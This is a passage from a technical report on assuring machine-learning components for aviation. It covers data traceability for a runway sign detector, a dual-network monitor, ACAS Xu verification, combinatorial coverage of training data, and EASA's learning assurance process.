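| Time of day | Dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk | 180, 156, 72, 144 |
| Distance to the sign | 10–12, 12–14, 14–16 m | 552 in a single row |
| Camera height | 1.0–1.3, 1.3–1.6, 1.6–1.9 m | 552 in a single row |
| Lateral offset | 0–0.7, 0.7–1.4, 1.4–2 m | No row |

In 2022 the team traced its test images by putting them in folders named after the requirements they covered. But one image can serve several requirements, and an image of a foggy morning in Boston serves at least three, so in 2023 the team tagged each file while preparing the data. It kept the written requirements in Polarion, a commercial requirements database, and wrote a tool called DataTrace that fetches them, links each one to the image files with the matching tag, and stores the links. DataTrace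 then produces the matrix and a histogram of how many images support each requirement. Reviewers used the matrix to pick sample images and check that they matched their tags.

A trace holds only for one version of the data, because teams add images and correct labels. Git, the usual version-control system for code, handles large image collections poorly. The team therefore added DVC, an open-source extension that keeps the images on a separate server while Git tracks a small text file that refers to them. An auditor can then match a trained network to the exact images used to train it, if the team also records which data version it used. The two networks in the 2023 design have separate datasets, which the team kept in separate repositories so that images could not accidentally move from one to the other.

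### Auditing the matrix

The time-of-day tags add up to 552, as expected with one per image, but the weather tags add up to only 480. At least 72 images (13%) therefore have no weather tag in the matrix, and more if some have two, such as rain and fog. Dmitriev and colleagues do not comment on the gap. The taggers may have missed a batch, or the images may show weather that the requirements do not list, such as an overcast sky. There are also 72 afternoon images, so a whole batch could have lost its weather tags, but the match may be a coincidence. All the counts except Boston's 218 are multiples of 12, which suggests that a script produced the images in batches and that something happened to a few of the Boston ones.

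The sampling review could not have found the 72 images because they have no weather tag and so appear in none of the weather rows. A reviewer who opens the images in the fog row can check only whether those images show fog. Finding images without a weather tag requires searching from images to requirements, and DataTrace stores the links needed for that search.

The matrix also has no row for San Francisco. If the 286 images that do not belong to Boston or San Diego all came from there, San Francisco would have the largest share of the data. Some may instead come from Anchorage, because the first network reuses the 2022 dataset, for which the team also captured images there. The 2023 requirements do not mention Anchorage, so any Anchorage images still in the dataset trace to no airport requirement. In conventional software, an auditor would ask why code that traced to no requirement was there.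 Distance and height have one row each, so the matrix shows that every image has a distance tag but not how many images fall into each band.

Even a complete matrix of this kind would not show how the conditions combine. The six conditions allow 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, and 552 images can show at most 43% of them. Some gaps are harmless, since 216 of the combinations put snow at San Francisco or San Diego, where it almost never snows, but single-tag counts don't separate these gaps from the important ones. There are 48 snow images and 48 San Diego images, and the matrix would look the same if every San Diego image showed snow and none of the Boston ones did. The counts also don't show that all the fog images come from one morning. An auditor would need counts of combinations, which researchers have worked out for satellite images of aircraft.

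The requirements are also loosely worded. A single snow image satisfies a requirement that the dataset "shall contain" snow images. If the team held back 30% of the images for testing, as it did in 2022, the test set would have about 14 snow images. Even if those images were independent, a network that classified all of them correctly would show, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate in snow is below about 19%.

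### Above the data requirements

DataTrace links images to data requirements, but a full trace also links the data requirements to the system requirements, which the team carried over unchanged from 2022. The system must recognise signs less than 75 metres away, while the data requirements stop at 16 metres. A third requirement, on the network, covers signs between 10 and 30 pixels high in an image of 128 by 128 pixels. No fixed camera can satisfy all three requirements, because a sign's height in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance. If a sign is at most 30 pixels high at 10 metres, it is at most 4 pixels high at 75 metres, which is too small for the network's requirement. If it is 10 pixels high at 75 metres, it is about 47 pixels high at 16 metres and larger when closer, so it is too large throughout the range that the data cover.

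The weather requirements have a similar problem. The system must operate in normal light and clear visibility, yet the data must include fog, snow and dusk. The 2022 tests treated poor visibility as an abnormal condition, in which the network passed if it either found the sign or reported nothing. The 2023 requirements do not state whether a missed sign in fog is a failure. The 96 fog images are therefore linked to a requirement that the data include fog, but not to any requirement about what the network should do in it.

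These contradictions show that every image can have a valid link to a data requirement even when the data requirements do not match what the system needs. They do not reveal a dangerous design, because the team picked the figures arbitrarily. Peer review of the text did not remove the mismatch, although a reviewer could find it with only the two lists of requirements and some arithmetic.

### Where the trace stops

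*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), from the same line of work, argues that a level D system can meet every applicable objective with standard methods if it stops learning before it enters service. Level C adds objectives about the software's internal design. Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 of them, from DO-178C and its supplement on model-based development. They report meeting 14 directly, covering four by testing the networks instead of the finished code, and justifying five through the system's architecture.

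However, the paper's table cites the architecture for only four of the five objectives. The other is about whether tests exercise how parts of the software exchange data and control each other. According to the table, conventional methods can satisfy it, but the team left that work out of scope.

The four objectives that the architecture has to cover are these:

- Identify derived low-level requirements and report them to the safety assessment.
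- Trace low-level requirements to high-level ones.
- Show that the tests cover the low-level requirements.
- Show that the tests execute every statement in the code.

A derived requirement is one that the designers introduce themselves and that does not follow from a higher-level requirement. Safety engineers want to see these because they may add behaviour nobody asked for. In a network, the equivalent would be something like treating any red panel as a sign. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically infeasible to identify such requirements in a trained network, because its weights do not trace back to requirements. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, reaches the same conclusion, and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to networks in its 2023 conference slides. According to the slides,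 statement coverage is also of little use, because a network runs much the same code for every image, so a few tests can execute all of it without revealing unintended behaviour or a shortage of data.

Some of the 14 objectives the team met directly also depend on how it assigned the roles. Because the team treats the network as the low-level requirements, testing it on images counts as showing that those requirements comply with the high-level ones. The team used peer review of the networks to meet the objective that low-level requirements conform to standards. Reviewers can check a network's layers and settings, but not what its weights do. The analysis is the team's own, and a certification authority might not accept every substitution.

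### Two networks and a monitor

The architecture comes from *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022). Two different networks process each image, and a safety monitor compares their outputs. If both outputs give the same class of sign and their bounding boxes overlap enough, the monitor passes on the first network's output. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. With this design, each network needs only level D to support a claim of level C for the whole system.

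The team made the networks as different as it could:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds signs in one step | Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Backbone | DarkNet-19, 19 layers | ResNet50, 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements also call for different hardware and different verifiers.

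To set the monitor's threshold, the team measured the overlap between the two networks' boxes on FlightGear test images, using intersection over union. The average was 0.66. The team chose a threshold of 0.32 to keep the output available more than 95% of the time. This threshold is lenient, since two boxes of equal size pass even when one is shifted sideways by half its width. The team then fitted a Beta distribution to the measurements. On that curve, only about 2% of pairs fall below 0.32, and a threshold of about 0.39 would still have kept the output available 95% of the time. The published standard deviation of 0.54 must be an error, because the fitted curve implies about 0.15 and no quantity between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.66 can have a standard deviation that large.

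This arrangement replaces evidence from traceability, which is meant to find unintended behaviour before the aircraft flies, with evidence from a monitor that limits the effect of that behaviour in flight. The monitor can do this only when the other network does not share the behaviour. If each network reported a wrong sign in one image out of 100 and the errors were independent, both would be wrong in one image out of 10,000. If the second network were also wrong on a quarter of the images the first got wrong, both would be wrong in one image out of 400.

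Different simulators, code and developers remove some shared causes of failure. An error in FlightGear's box coordinates will not appear in the X-Plane data, and a bug in one training library should not affect the other network. But both networks use the same camera, so glare or dirt on the lens affects both. Both datasets follow the same written requirements, so neither has to include a sign beyond 16 metres or one that is bent or half buried in snow. Fog also hides a sign from any network that relies on visible light. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, lists such shared weaknesses as a reason to doubt monitored systems, since a sensor and its guard may have difficulty in the same situations. It recommends giving the guard a different type of input, or estimating how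 dependent the two are and allowing for it, but the runway sign design does neither.

Overlap between boxes is also the wrong way to measure the networks' independence, which depends on how often both fail on the same image. Overlap shows how closely they agree on where a sign is. Dmitriev and colleagues do not report the rate of joint failures. They could hardly have estimated it, because the second network scored an average precision of 100% on its small test set, leaving almost no errors that the two networks could share.

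The monitor also protects only against wrong signs, which it suppresses unless both networks make the same mistake. It can make missed signs more common, because the system reports a sign only when both networks find it. If each finds 95% of signs and their misses are independent, the pair confirms about 90%. For the braking aid discussed earlier, whose recall target allowed for misses and left out false alarms, adding this monitor would make the critical failure more frequent. The invalid flag could at least warn the crew when only one network sees the sign, but when neither does, the monitor has nothing to compare and the crew gets no warning.

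### Examples and the general case

Bloomfield and colleagues, who worked at the safety consultancy Adelard, also raise an objection to data traceability itself. Engineers can trace a requirement to training images and test cases but not to the part of the model that fulfils it, so they can show that particular examples are covered but not that the model meets the requirement in every case. Labelling the data by hazard helps an auditor see that difficult cases are present, but it does not show that the model handles all such cases.

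Testers of conventional code can group inputs that the code treats alike into equivalence classes and test a few examples from each. If the code compares the pedal position with a fixed limit, they can test one value on each side of the limit and a few near it. In their 2022 paper, Dmitriev and colleagues concede that this approach is impractical for networks, since nobody can tell which images a network treats alike. The tag "fog" names a class that matters to people, but the network may process two foggy images quite differently.

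Bloomfield and colleagues regard training data as the source of most low-level requirements, while the runway sign team treats them as high-level requirements. The objection applies to both schemes because the chain breaks between the data and the trained model. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest running more tests for each requirement, including repeat tests after every change, and writing more precise requirements that state which cases the system can and cannot detect. They accept that these steps only reduce the doubt. A narrower requirement may also make the system less useful, and the people who accept the risk need to know the system's limits.

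The tags are still useful within those limits. When a network fails in snow, an engineer can find the 48 images meant to train it for snow, look at them and add more. Engineers can also use the tags to estimate recall separately for each condition, as CUBICS does.

### ACAS Xu, where the requirement covers every input

Engineers could prove some general cases for one learned system in aviation, ACAS Xu, which helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It advises them to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or reports that there is no conflict. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB that scores each of the five advisories in each situation, with the lowest score marking the best action. Because certified avionics have little memory, researchers trained networks to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (2017), named after its proof method, describes 45 such networks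 that together need less than 3 MB.

Here the training data are close to a complete specification because the table has an answer for every situation on its grid. Engineers therefore don't have to check whether they left out a condition such as fog. Each network has only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. An engineer can write a requirement as a set of inequalities on these numbers, such as "if the intruder is straight ahead within this range, the network never advises 'clear of conflict'".

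Reluplex tries to prove such a requirement by searching for an input that violates it. Each network has 300 nodes, called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once Reluplex has fixed which nodes pass their numbers on, the network reduces to linear equations that standard methods can solve. But there are up to 2^300 combinations, so Reluplex postpones each choice for as long as it can and uses the limits on the inputs to rule out most combinations. Fixing about 10% of the nodes often determined the rest. If the search ends without finding a violation, the requirement holds for every input in the region.

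The researchers checked ten properties. Six held on every network they tested. A seventh, which concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower, held for 41 of 45 networks after more than four days of computing, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Another check, on a single network, also ran out of time.

The other two properties failed. One required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The proof had exposed a faulty requirement, although relaxing a requirement after a failure needs its own justification. The other property failed because a network gave advice that disagreed with the table, as simulations had already suggested.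 The researchers planned to retrain that network. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) also reproduces a comparison in which the network has unsafe regions that the original table lacks. Complete data therefore did not guarantee a correct network. Engineers found the errors because they could check the network against an independent specification.

Reluplex's results are not strictly guaranteed, because it uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Later tools are much faster. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) ran the ten properties as 186 separate checks with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas the original checks took from seconds to days and some never finished. Even with faster tools, each proof covers only a single decision, while a collision results from a series of decisions and the movement of two aircraft. In *Neural Network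 Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues therefore evaluate the network together with the aircraft it steers. They argue that a network of this kind cannot be certified for use on aircraft unless engineers can verify it exhaustively. To guarantee safety across the whole operating domain, one proposed certification workflow adds a safety net that does not use machine learning. The runway sign monitor has a similar role.

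The ACAS Xu proofs do not trace requirements to individual weights either, because they check the whole network against the requirement. The runway sign classifier cannot be checked this way, mainly because its requirement is not a formula. Its input is 49,152 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and nobody can write inequalities that separate the images with a sign in fog from those without one. Durand and colleagues add that formal verifiers are slow and do not scale to the larger models used in real aerospace applications.

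One property engineers can state for images is that small changes to the pixels of a given picture do not change the network's answer. Bloomfield and colleagues examined proofs of this property and concluded that they add only limited confidence, because such small changes pose very little risk in applications like autonomous vehicles. A proof that a network still recognises one foggy sign after slight pixel changes also does not show that it will recognise the next sign in fog.

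## Whether the data cover the operating conditions: satellite images of aircraft

The runway sign team's matrix shows that its data include images in fog and images from Boston, but not whether they include images in fog from Boston. Many teams respond to such doubts by calling their data "representative", which an auditor cannot check until somebody decides what to count. Researchers at Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed counting combinations of conditions, a technique from software testing, and tried it on satellite images of aircraft.

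Software testers count combinations because some programs fail only when particular conditions occur together. *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (Kuhn, 2024) describes NIST's analysis of software failures in 15 years of medical device recalls. A single factor caused 65% of the faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. NIST has since examined browsers, servers, databases and other software, and has found no failure involving more than six factors. A tester who tries every pair of values will therefore trigger most faults of this kind without testing every complete combination.

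It is less certain that trained models fail in the same way. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, points out that combinatorial testing assumes most failures involve only a few factors. One of Kuhn's own examples is a road accident in which a high trailer stood across the road, its white side against a bright sky. He counts four factors in the accident, so a test set could contain every pair of conditions and still lack that scene.

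### Counting pairs of conditions

In this method a factor is a condition that can vary, such as the weather. A *t*-way combination gives one value to each of *t* factors, so "fog at dawn" is a two-way combination. The *t*-way coverage of a dataset $D$ is the share of valid combinations that appear in it at least once:

$$CC_t(D) = \frac{|D_t|}{|U_t|}$$

Here $U_t$ is the set of all valid *t*-way combinations and $D_t$ is the set of those that the dataset contains. Suppose an airport team has four types of weather and four times of day, and its images show these pairs:

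| | Dawn | Morning | Afternoon | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Present | – | – | – |
| Rain | – | Present | – | – |
| Snow | – | – | Present | – |
| Fog | – | – | – | Present |

The images include every type of weather and every time of day, so one-way coverage is 100%. They include only 4 of the 16 pairs of weather and time of day, so two-way coverage is 25%. Adding 10,000 more images of fog at dusk would not change that, but adding one image of fog at dawn would raise it to 31%.

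Pairs are much easier to cover than complete combinations. The runway sign requirements allow 1,296 combinations but only 166 pairs of values, or 164 if the team rules out snow in San Francisco and San Diego. Each image shows 15 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images could include them all. But someone has to decide which pairs are valid, and an auditor should be able to see that decision, because ruling out a missing pair raises the coverage without adding any data.

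Coverage against all valid combinations does not show whether a model is ready for one particular place. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore introduced set-difference coverage, the share of the target's combinations that are absent from the training data:

$$SDCC_t(T \setminus S) = \frac{|T_t \setminus S_t|}{|T_t|}$$

$S$ is the source, the training data, and $T$ is the target, where the model will work. If images from a new airport show fog at dawn, fog in the morning, fog at dusk, rain in the morning and fair afternoons, three of those five pairs are missing from the training data in the table, so the set difference is 60%. The result depends on which airport is the source. If a model were trained at the new airport and moved to the old one, two of the old airport's four pairs would be missing from its training data, so the set difference would be 50%.

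SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, was verified on three types of pedestrian, but two of them, the child and the road worker, were missing from its development data. The set difference is therefore two out of three. The measure would have directed an auditor to both types, but it would not have shown that only the road worker would cause serious problems.

### Planes in Southern and Northern California

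Lanus and her co-authors tested the idea on *PlanesNet*, a public collection of 32,000 satellite images of California, each 20 by 20 pixels and labelled as showing a plane or no plane. They split the images into North and South and trained a model on each part. The model trained on the South was less accurate on images from the North. The model trained on the North did as well on images from the South as on those from its own region, although it had only half as many training images.

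Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), a team that included Lanus and Freeman, describe the factors in a set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*. The 12 factors were the average and variance of each of six colour measures (red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness). The team divided each factor's range into three equal bins and paired each bin with the label "plane" or "no plane", giving 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

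| | Southern images | Northern images |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs present, out of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
| Pairs missing from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |
| Model trained here, then used in the other region | Accuracy fell | No fall |

The set difference matches the direction of the drop in accuracy. The northern images contained eight pairs missing from the southern training data, all in images with planes. The model trained on the southern data reached 93% accuracy on the northern images, against a target of 98%.

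The eight missing pairs probably overlap, and the training data may have lacked only two kinds of image, planes in dark scenes and planes in scenes with strong contrasts. Four of the pairs are planes in the lowest bin for red, green, blue and brightness, and the other four are planes in the highest bin for the variance of red, blue, hue and brightness. Brightness is the highest of the three colour values in each pixel, so these factors rise and fall together. Adding more colour measures would therefore produce more missing pairs without revealing a new gap.

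The pairs are also simpler than "two-way" suggests, because each one joins a colour bin to a label. The test therefore checked whether planes appeared at every level of every colour measure, but not whether two operating conditions occurred together. In the airport example, this is like checking that the data include signs in fog and signs at dawn, without checking for signs in fog at dawn.

*Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary by a group that includes Kuhn, Lanus and Freeman, claims that the measure could have predicted the result. In his 2024 talk, Kuhn was more cautious and called for much more work on the link between set difference and accuracy. His caution seems right, because the experiment compares only one pair of regions, and a measure unrelated to accuracy would have had an even chance of pointing in the correct direction.

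### How much of the error the gap explains

Cody and colleagues also used the measure to choose new training images. They switched to five-way combinations and found that 18% of those in the Northern data were absent from the Southern data. They added the Northern images that contained these combinations to the training data, and compared the result with adding the same number of randomly chosen Northern images.

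| Training data | Accuracy on the Northern images tested |
|---|---|
| Southern images only | 93% |
| Plus 146 images with missing combinations that include the label | 96% |
| Plus 146 random images | 95% |
| Plus 157 images with any missing combination | 97% |
| Plus 157 random images | 95% |

Retraining part of the network on 80% of the Northern images, about 8,700, gave 98% accuracy. Choosing images by their missing combinations therefore seems to adapt a model with very few new images, but the comparison with random selection has two weaknesses. First, each model was tested on the Northern images not selected for its training, so the targeted selection removed the images with unfamiliar combinations from the test, while the random selection left nearly all of them in. If the model would have misclassified those images, removing them could by itself raise accuracy by about 1.4 points,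 which is most of the targeted selection's advantage. Second, the random images raised accuracy by two points although they enlarged the training set by only 0.7%. Some of each gain may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs, and the slides don't report the size of that variation.

The numbers also limit how much of the original fall in accuracy the missing combinations can explain. At 93% accuracy, the Southern model misclassified about 760 Northern images. If the 157 images were all those with an unfamiliar combination, as the slides imply, they account for at most about a fifth of the errors, and the model made the rest on images whose combinations it had seen in training. The gap in coverage may have been a symptom of a wider difference between the regions, in which case it would still be a useful warning but would not fully explain the fall.

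Other experiments support a link between coverage and error without showing that it is reliable. In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman (2025) report that a model tested on modified images of handwritten digits did better when all of an image's combinations had appeared in training than when some had not. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) reports that the usefulness of coverage depends heavily on the dataset. It also reports better results on six datasets with metric learning, which trains a network to represent images of different classes as far apart as possible. An engineer would find it hard to trace these learned features to an ODD because they do not correspond to named conditions such as fog.

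Newer work separates the effect of variety in the training data from the effect of volume. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on some pairs of skills, such as drawing an object of a given size at a given position, and tested them on pairs it had held back. The generator drew the correct size 46.3% of the time when the training data covered 25% of the position-and-size pairs, and 99.7% of the time when it covered 75%. Adding more images of the same pairs did not consistently improve the results. One combination, shape and number of objects, did not improve with coverage, and the generator still drew the correct shape only 10.0% of the time at 75%. In most of those images the objects touched and merged into one.

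*M³-Test* (2026), which presents a method for testing models that answer questions about pictures, raises a problem with the definition of two-way coverage, because the guarantee depends on how the tester divides the inputs into factors. If "type of change to the image" and "strength of the change" are separate factors, a small test suite can cover every pair. If each combination of type and strength counts as one value, the tester needs many more cases for 100% coverage. The paper therefore judges a test suite by the failures it exposes.

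None of these experiments compares a system's coverage before release with its errors in service. The experiments support using coverage to look for gaps in the data, but an assurance argument that cites 95% coverage as evidence of a low failure rate would need field results from the system itself.

### Which conditions to count

A program can calculate colour measures from any image, but systems engineers don't write ODDs in terms of average saturation. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) examined which conditions that an ODD could contain affect a model that detects aircraft. They used *RarePlanes*, a collection from CosmiQ Works and AI.Reverie with 253 real satellite scenes as well as synthetic images.

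They built one test set that covers every combination. For each combination, they trained a new model from scratch on data that excluded it and kept everything else the same, including the size of the training set. If the model does worse on test images that contain the excluded combination than on the others, the condition matters. The table gives the p-values, each of which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect.

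| Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome (type of landscape) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Image resolution | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Season | 0.149 | 0.038 |
| Viewing angle | 0.641 | 0.239 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, every condition except viewing angle has a significant effect on recall. A common correction for testing five conditions lowers the threshold to 0.01, which only biome and hour of day meet. A large p-value may mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect, so an engineer should hesitate before dropping viewing angle from the ODD. A safety assessment needs the size of the drop in recall, which the p-values do not measure.

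Unlike the runway sign requirements, this experiment gives a reason for choosing one list of conditions over another. However, the team has to train a model for every combination it wants to examine, and the answer may change with a different network.

### What full coverage can hide

A dataset can have 100% two-way coverage and still represent the operating conditions poorly. Coverage records only whether a combination appears, so one image of fog at dawn counts as much as 1,000. One example of a combination cannot show that the model works for it, though Kuhn's slides present the combinations in the training and test data as those for which the model works. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge that coverage ignores frequency, which matters for models that learn statistically, and they describe work on measures of frequency as preliminary. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* page lists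 a newer measure that compares how often each combination occurs in different classes.

How often each pair occurs in service matters too. Suppose 80% of an airport's traffic taxis in fair weather. A dataset with only the four fair-weather pairs would have 25% coverage but match 80% of the traffic, while one with only the other 12 pairs would have 75% coverage but match 20% of the traffic. Neither percentage is enough alone, since the rare pairs may be the dangerous ones.

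Labelling errors usually make coverage look higher than it is. If somebody tags one image of fog at dusk as fog at dawn, coverage in the airport example rises from 25% to 31%, although the data cover no new conditions. These errors do the most harm in the emptiest parts of the table, where a single wrong tag can hide a gap.

Conditions that nobody thought to list are the hardest to find. Lanus and colleagues cite a classifier that appeared to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to recognise snow, because its training data contained no huskies in snow. If "background" is not on the list of factors, the data can contain every listed combination and the model can still learn the wrong rule.

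Engineers can look for such gaps by comparing the images without naming any conditions. Cody and colleagues used a pre-trained network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and then measured how far the Northern images were from the Southern ones. They based this on a result from learning theory, $\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + d + C$, where $\epsilon_T$ and $\epsilon_S$ are the errors in the target and source regions, $d$ is the distance between the regions, and $C$ is a constant. The Northern planes that the model missed lay away from the centre of the Southern planes. An engineer can use such a distance to detect a change, but still has to find out what changed before writing a requirement about it.

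### Ranges, frequencies and the limits of the model

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the ODD instead of the dataset. Pai, who derived the recall target for the braking aid, is a co-author, and the others come from Thales, Airbus and Rockdale Systems. The paper describes an ODD by its parameters, the permitted range of each and, where relevant, how often the values occur over a given period. The parameters include the weather, the aircraft's own movements and the health of the system, such as whether it must work with a failed sensor.

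They then allocate the ODD downwards, as systems engineers do with requirements. In their example, the learned component must support take-offs at up to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Too few data exist for take-offs below sea level, so the model's own ODD begins at sea level. The component is therefore required to keep lower take-offs away from the model, for instance with an input filter, and pass them to another function. An auditor can test whether it meets this requirement.

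Kaakai and colleagues also classify the data that a system may meet in operation. Two of their categories correspond to the hidden problems of coverage:

| Category | Meaning | Example from take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | A combination of limits that does not occur | Standing still at 15,000 feet, where no runway exists |
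| Outlier | The data lie outside the ODD | A take-off below sea level, for the model |
| Inlier | A processing error makes wrong data look normal | A reading of 20,000 feet scaled to 2,000 |
| Novelty | The data look normal because the ODD lacks a parameter | Warm air that changes the Mach number, when the ODD lists only speed and altitude |

An inlier, like a wrong weather tag, makes the data appear to cover conditions that they don't. Kaakai and colleagues suggest checking inputs for inliers by comparing them with an independent source, such as a second altitude source. Novelty may go undetected by every check during operation, because if the system could detect the missing parameter, the ODD would already include it. Engineers can sometimes catch the effects of novelty when the model's output leaves the permitted range, but otherwise they depend on a thorough search for parameters during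 development.

This approach requires frequencies, which coverage does not measure, but gives no method for checking that a dataset matches them. Kaakai and colleagues leave verifying ODD coverage to a later paper and note that aviation standards had no process for it. Engineers could use combinatorial coverage for part of this verification, with the ODD's parameters as factors, but they would still have to divide continuous quantities such as altitude into bins.

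An ODD and its requirements consist of words and symbols such as "fog", while a trained model works with statistical patterns. To connect them, *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* (Paardekooper and Borth, SAE International, 2024) combines a probabilistic model of the ODD, an analysis of how the AI can fail and with what effects, and a fitness-for-purpose model of how the whole system behaves in its surroundings.

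In an invented example of such a calculation, the ODD model gives a 1% chance that an aircraft taxis in fog at dawn. According to the failure analysis, the component misses one sign in 50 in those conditions. In the system model, pilots overlook one in ten of the signs that the component misses. For each sign, the chance that the aircraft is taxiing in fog at dawn and both the component and the pilots miss it is then 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 2 in 100,000. A team with no images of fog at dawn cannot supply the one-in-50 figure, so it cannot complete the calculation. Paardekooper and Borth argue that reasoning about the system in its environment is essential for deciding whether it meets its requirements. They describe their method as an outline, so its value for a real system has yet to be shown.

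### Who holds the data in US defence

Set-difference coverage needs a description of the training data and of the operating conditions, and in US defence these often belong to different organisations. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, explain the division. One co-author works for the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that oversees the last of the three phases of testing:

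| Phase | Who tests | Main object of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor testing | The company that builds the system | The model and the product around it |
| Developmental testing | Government testers during development | The system against its specification |
| Operational testing | Separate government testers | The system in realistic missions |

The company has the training data, but the Department of Defense may have no right to see them. The department may also hold sensitive data from real missions that it cannot share with the company. Seif and colleagues conclude that test programmes will need help combining information about a model's performance across the three phases. They describe an official effort, called "shift left", to remove these barriers by bringing realistic conditions into earlier tests.

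According to *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026), evaluators typically have only a final test set, with no access to the training data or design choices. The paper proposes to find conditions that the test set lacks, estimate which ones are likely to affect the model most, and generate synthetic images of them. This improves the test, but evaluators still cannot tell whether the training data also lack those conditions.

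This gap is awkward for the department because its own "reliable" principle, according to Lanus and Freeman, requires AI systems to have explicit, well-defined uses and to undergo testing throughout their life. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on AI testing for the Air Force, adds that scores from training mean little for operations unless the training data represent the defined conditions of deployment. It calls for data that are sound, meaning that each sample is a legitimate input, and complete, meaning that the samples cover the possible inputs. It considers completeness much the harder requirement. When conditions change and a team retrains the model, testers must evaluate the new version.

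MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, has a test process called Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right (SEPTAR). Lanus and Freeman report that SEPTAR lists two differences between AI and ordinary software that make it hard to know when testing is sufficient. AI systems may give different outputs for similar inputs, and their requirements are often implicit in the training data. If the requirements are implicit in the training data, operational testers who cannot see that data are missing part of the specification.

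The organisations could exchange a summary instead of the images. Lanus and colleagues propose adding coverage of combinations to the data cards that describe a dataset. Their example is a sponsor with a model trained in the desert and a mission in the Arctic. The sponsor uses the model if its training data cover the mission's conditions, or another model if that one's data cover them better. Otherwise, people supervise the system more closely where data are missing, or the team collects data and retrains the model. The department could compare the datasets using only a list of the combinations in each, so the company could keep its images and the department would not have to release its mission data.

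The company and the department would have to use the same factors and bins, or the lists would not match. The department would also have to trust the company's tags, because a government tester with only the list could not check the tags against the images.

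## Standards that fix where system engineering hands over to machine learning

A company that trains a model and an authority that tests the aircraft can compare their evidence only if they agree beforehand on what each must deliver. The aviation and car industries are both writing such agreements into standards. In both industries, systems engineers allocate requirements to a defined unit that contains the trained model, and machine-learning engineers return the unit with evidence. The industries differ on what belongs inside the unit, how serious its failures are allowed to be, and how much of the evidence must be numerical.

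### From a V to a W

EASA worked out the aviation version with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based aids for pilots. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reports that their first joint study introduced "learning assurance". Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that a second, ten-month project developed it as an addition to development assurance, the system of prescribed and recorded steps behind the DALs. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives EASA's definition of learning assurance as the planned actions that provide adequate confidence that a team has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The result must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise and be robust.

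The V-model has a single lowest point, where programmers write code. A learned component has two, because engineers build it twice. They first train a model, usually on powerful computers with software that could never fly. Then they convert it into an inference model, the fixed version that runs on the aircraft's own processor. Joining the two descents and climbs gives a W:

1. Systems engineers allocate requirements to the learned component.
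2. The team writes data requirements, then collects, labels and divides the data.
3. It chooses a model design and trains the model.
4. It tests the trained model on data it has held back. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. It converts the trained model for the aircraft's hardware.
6. It tests the converted model, checks the component against its requirements and returns it to system testing.

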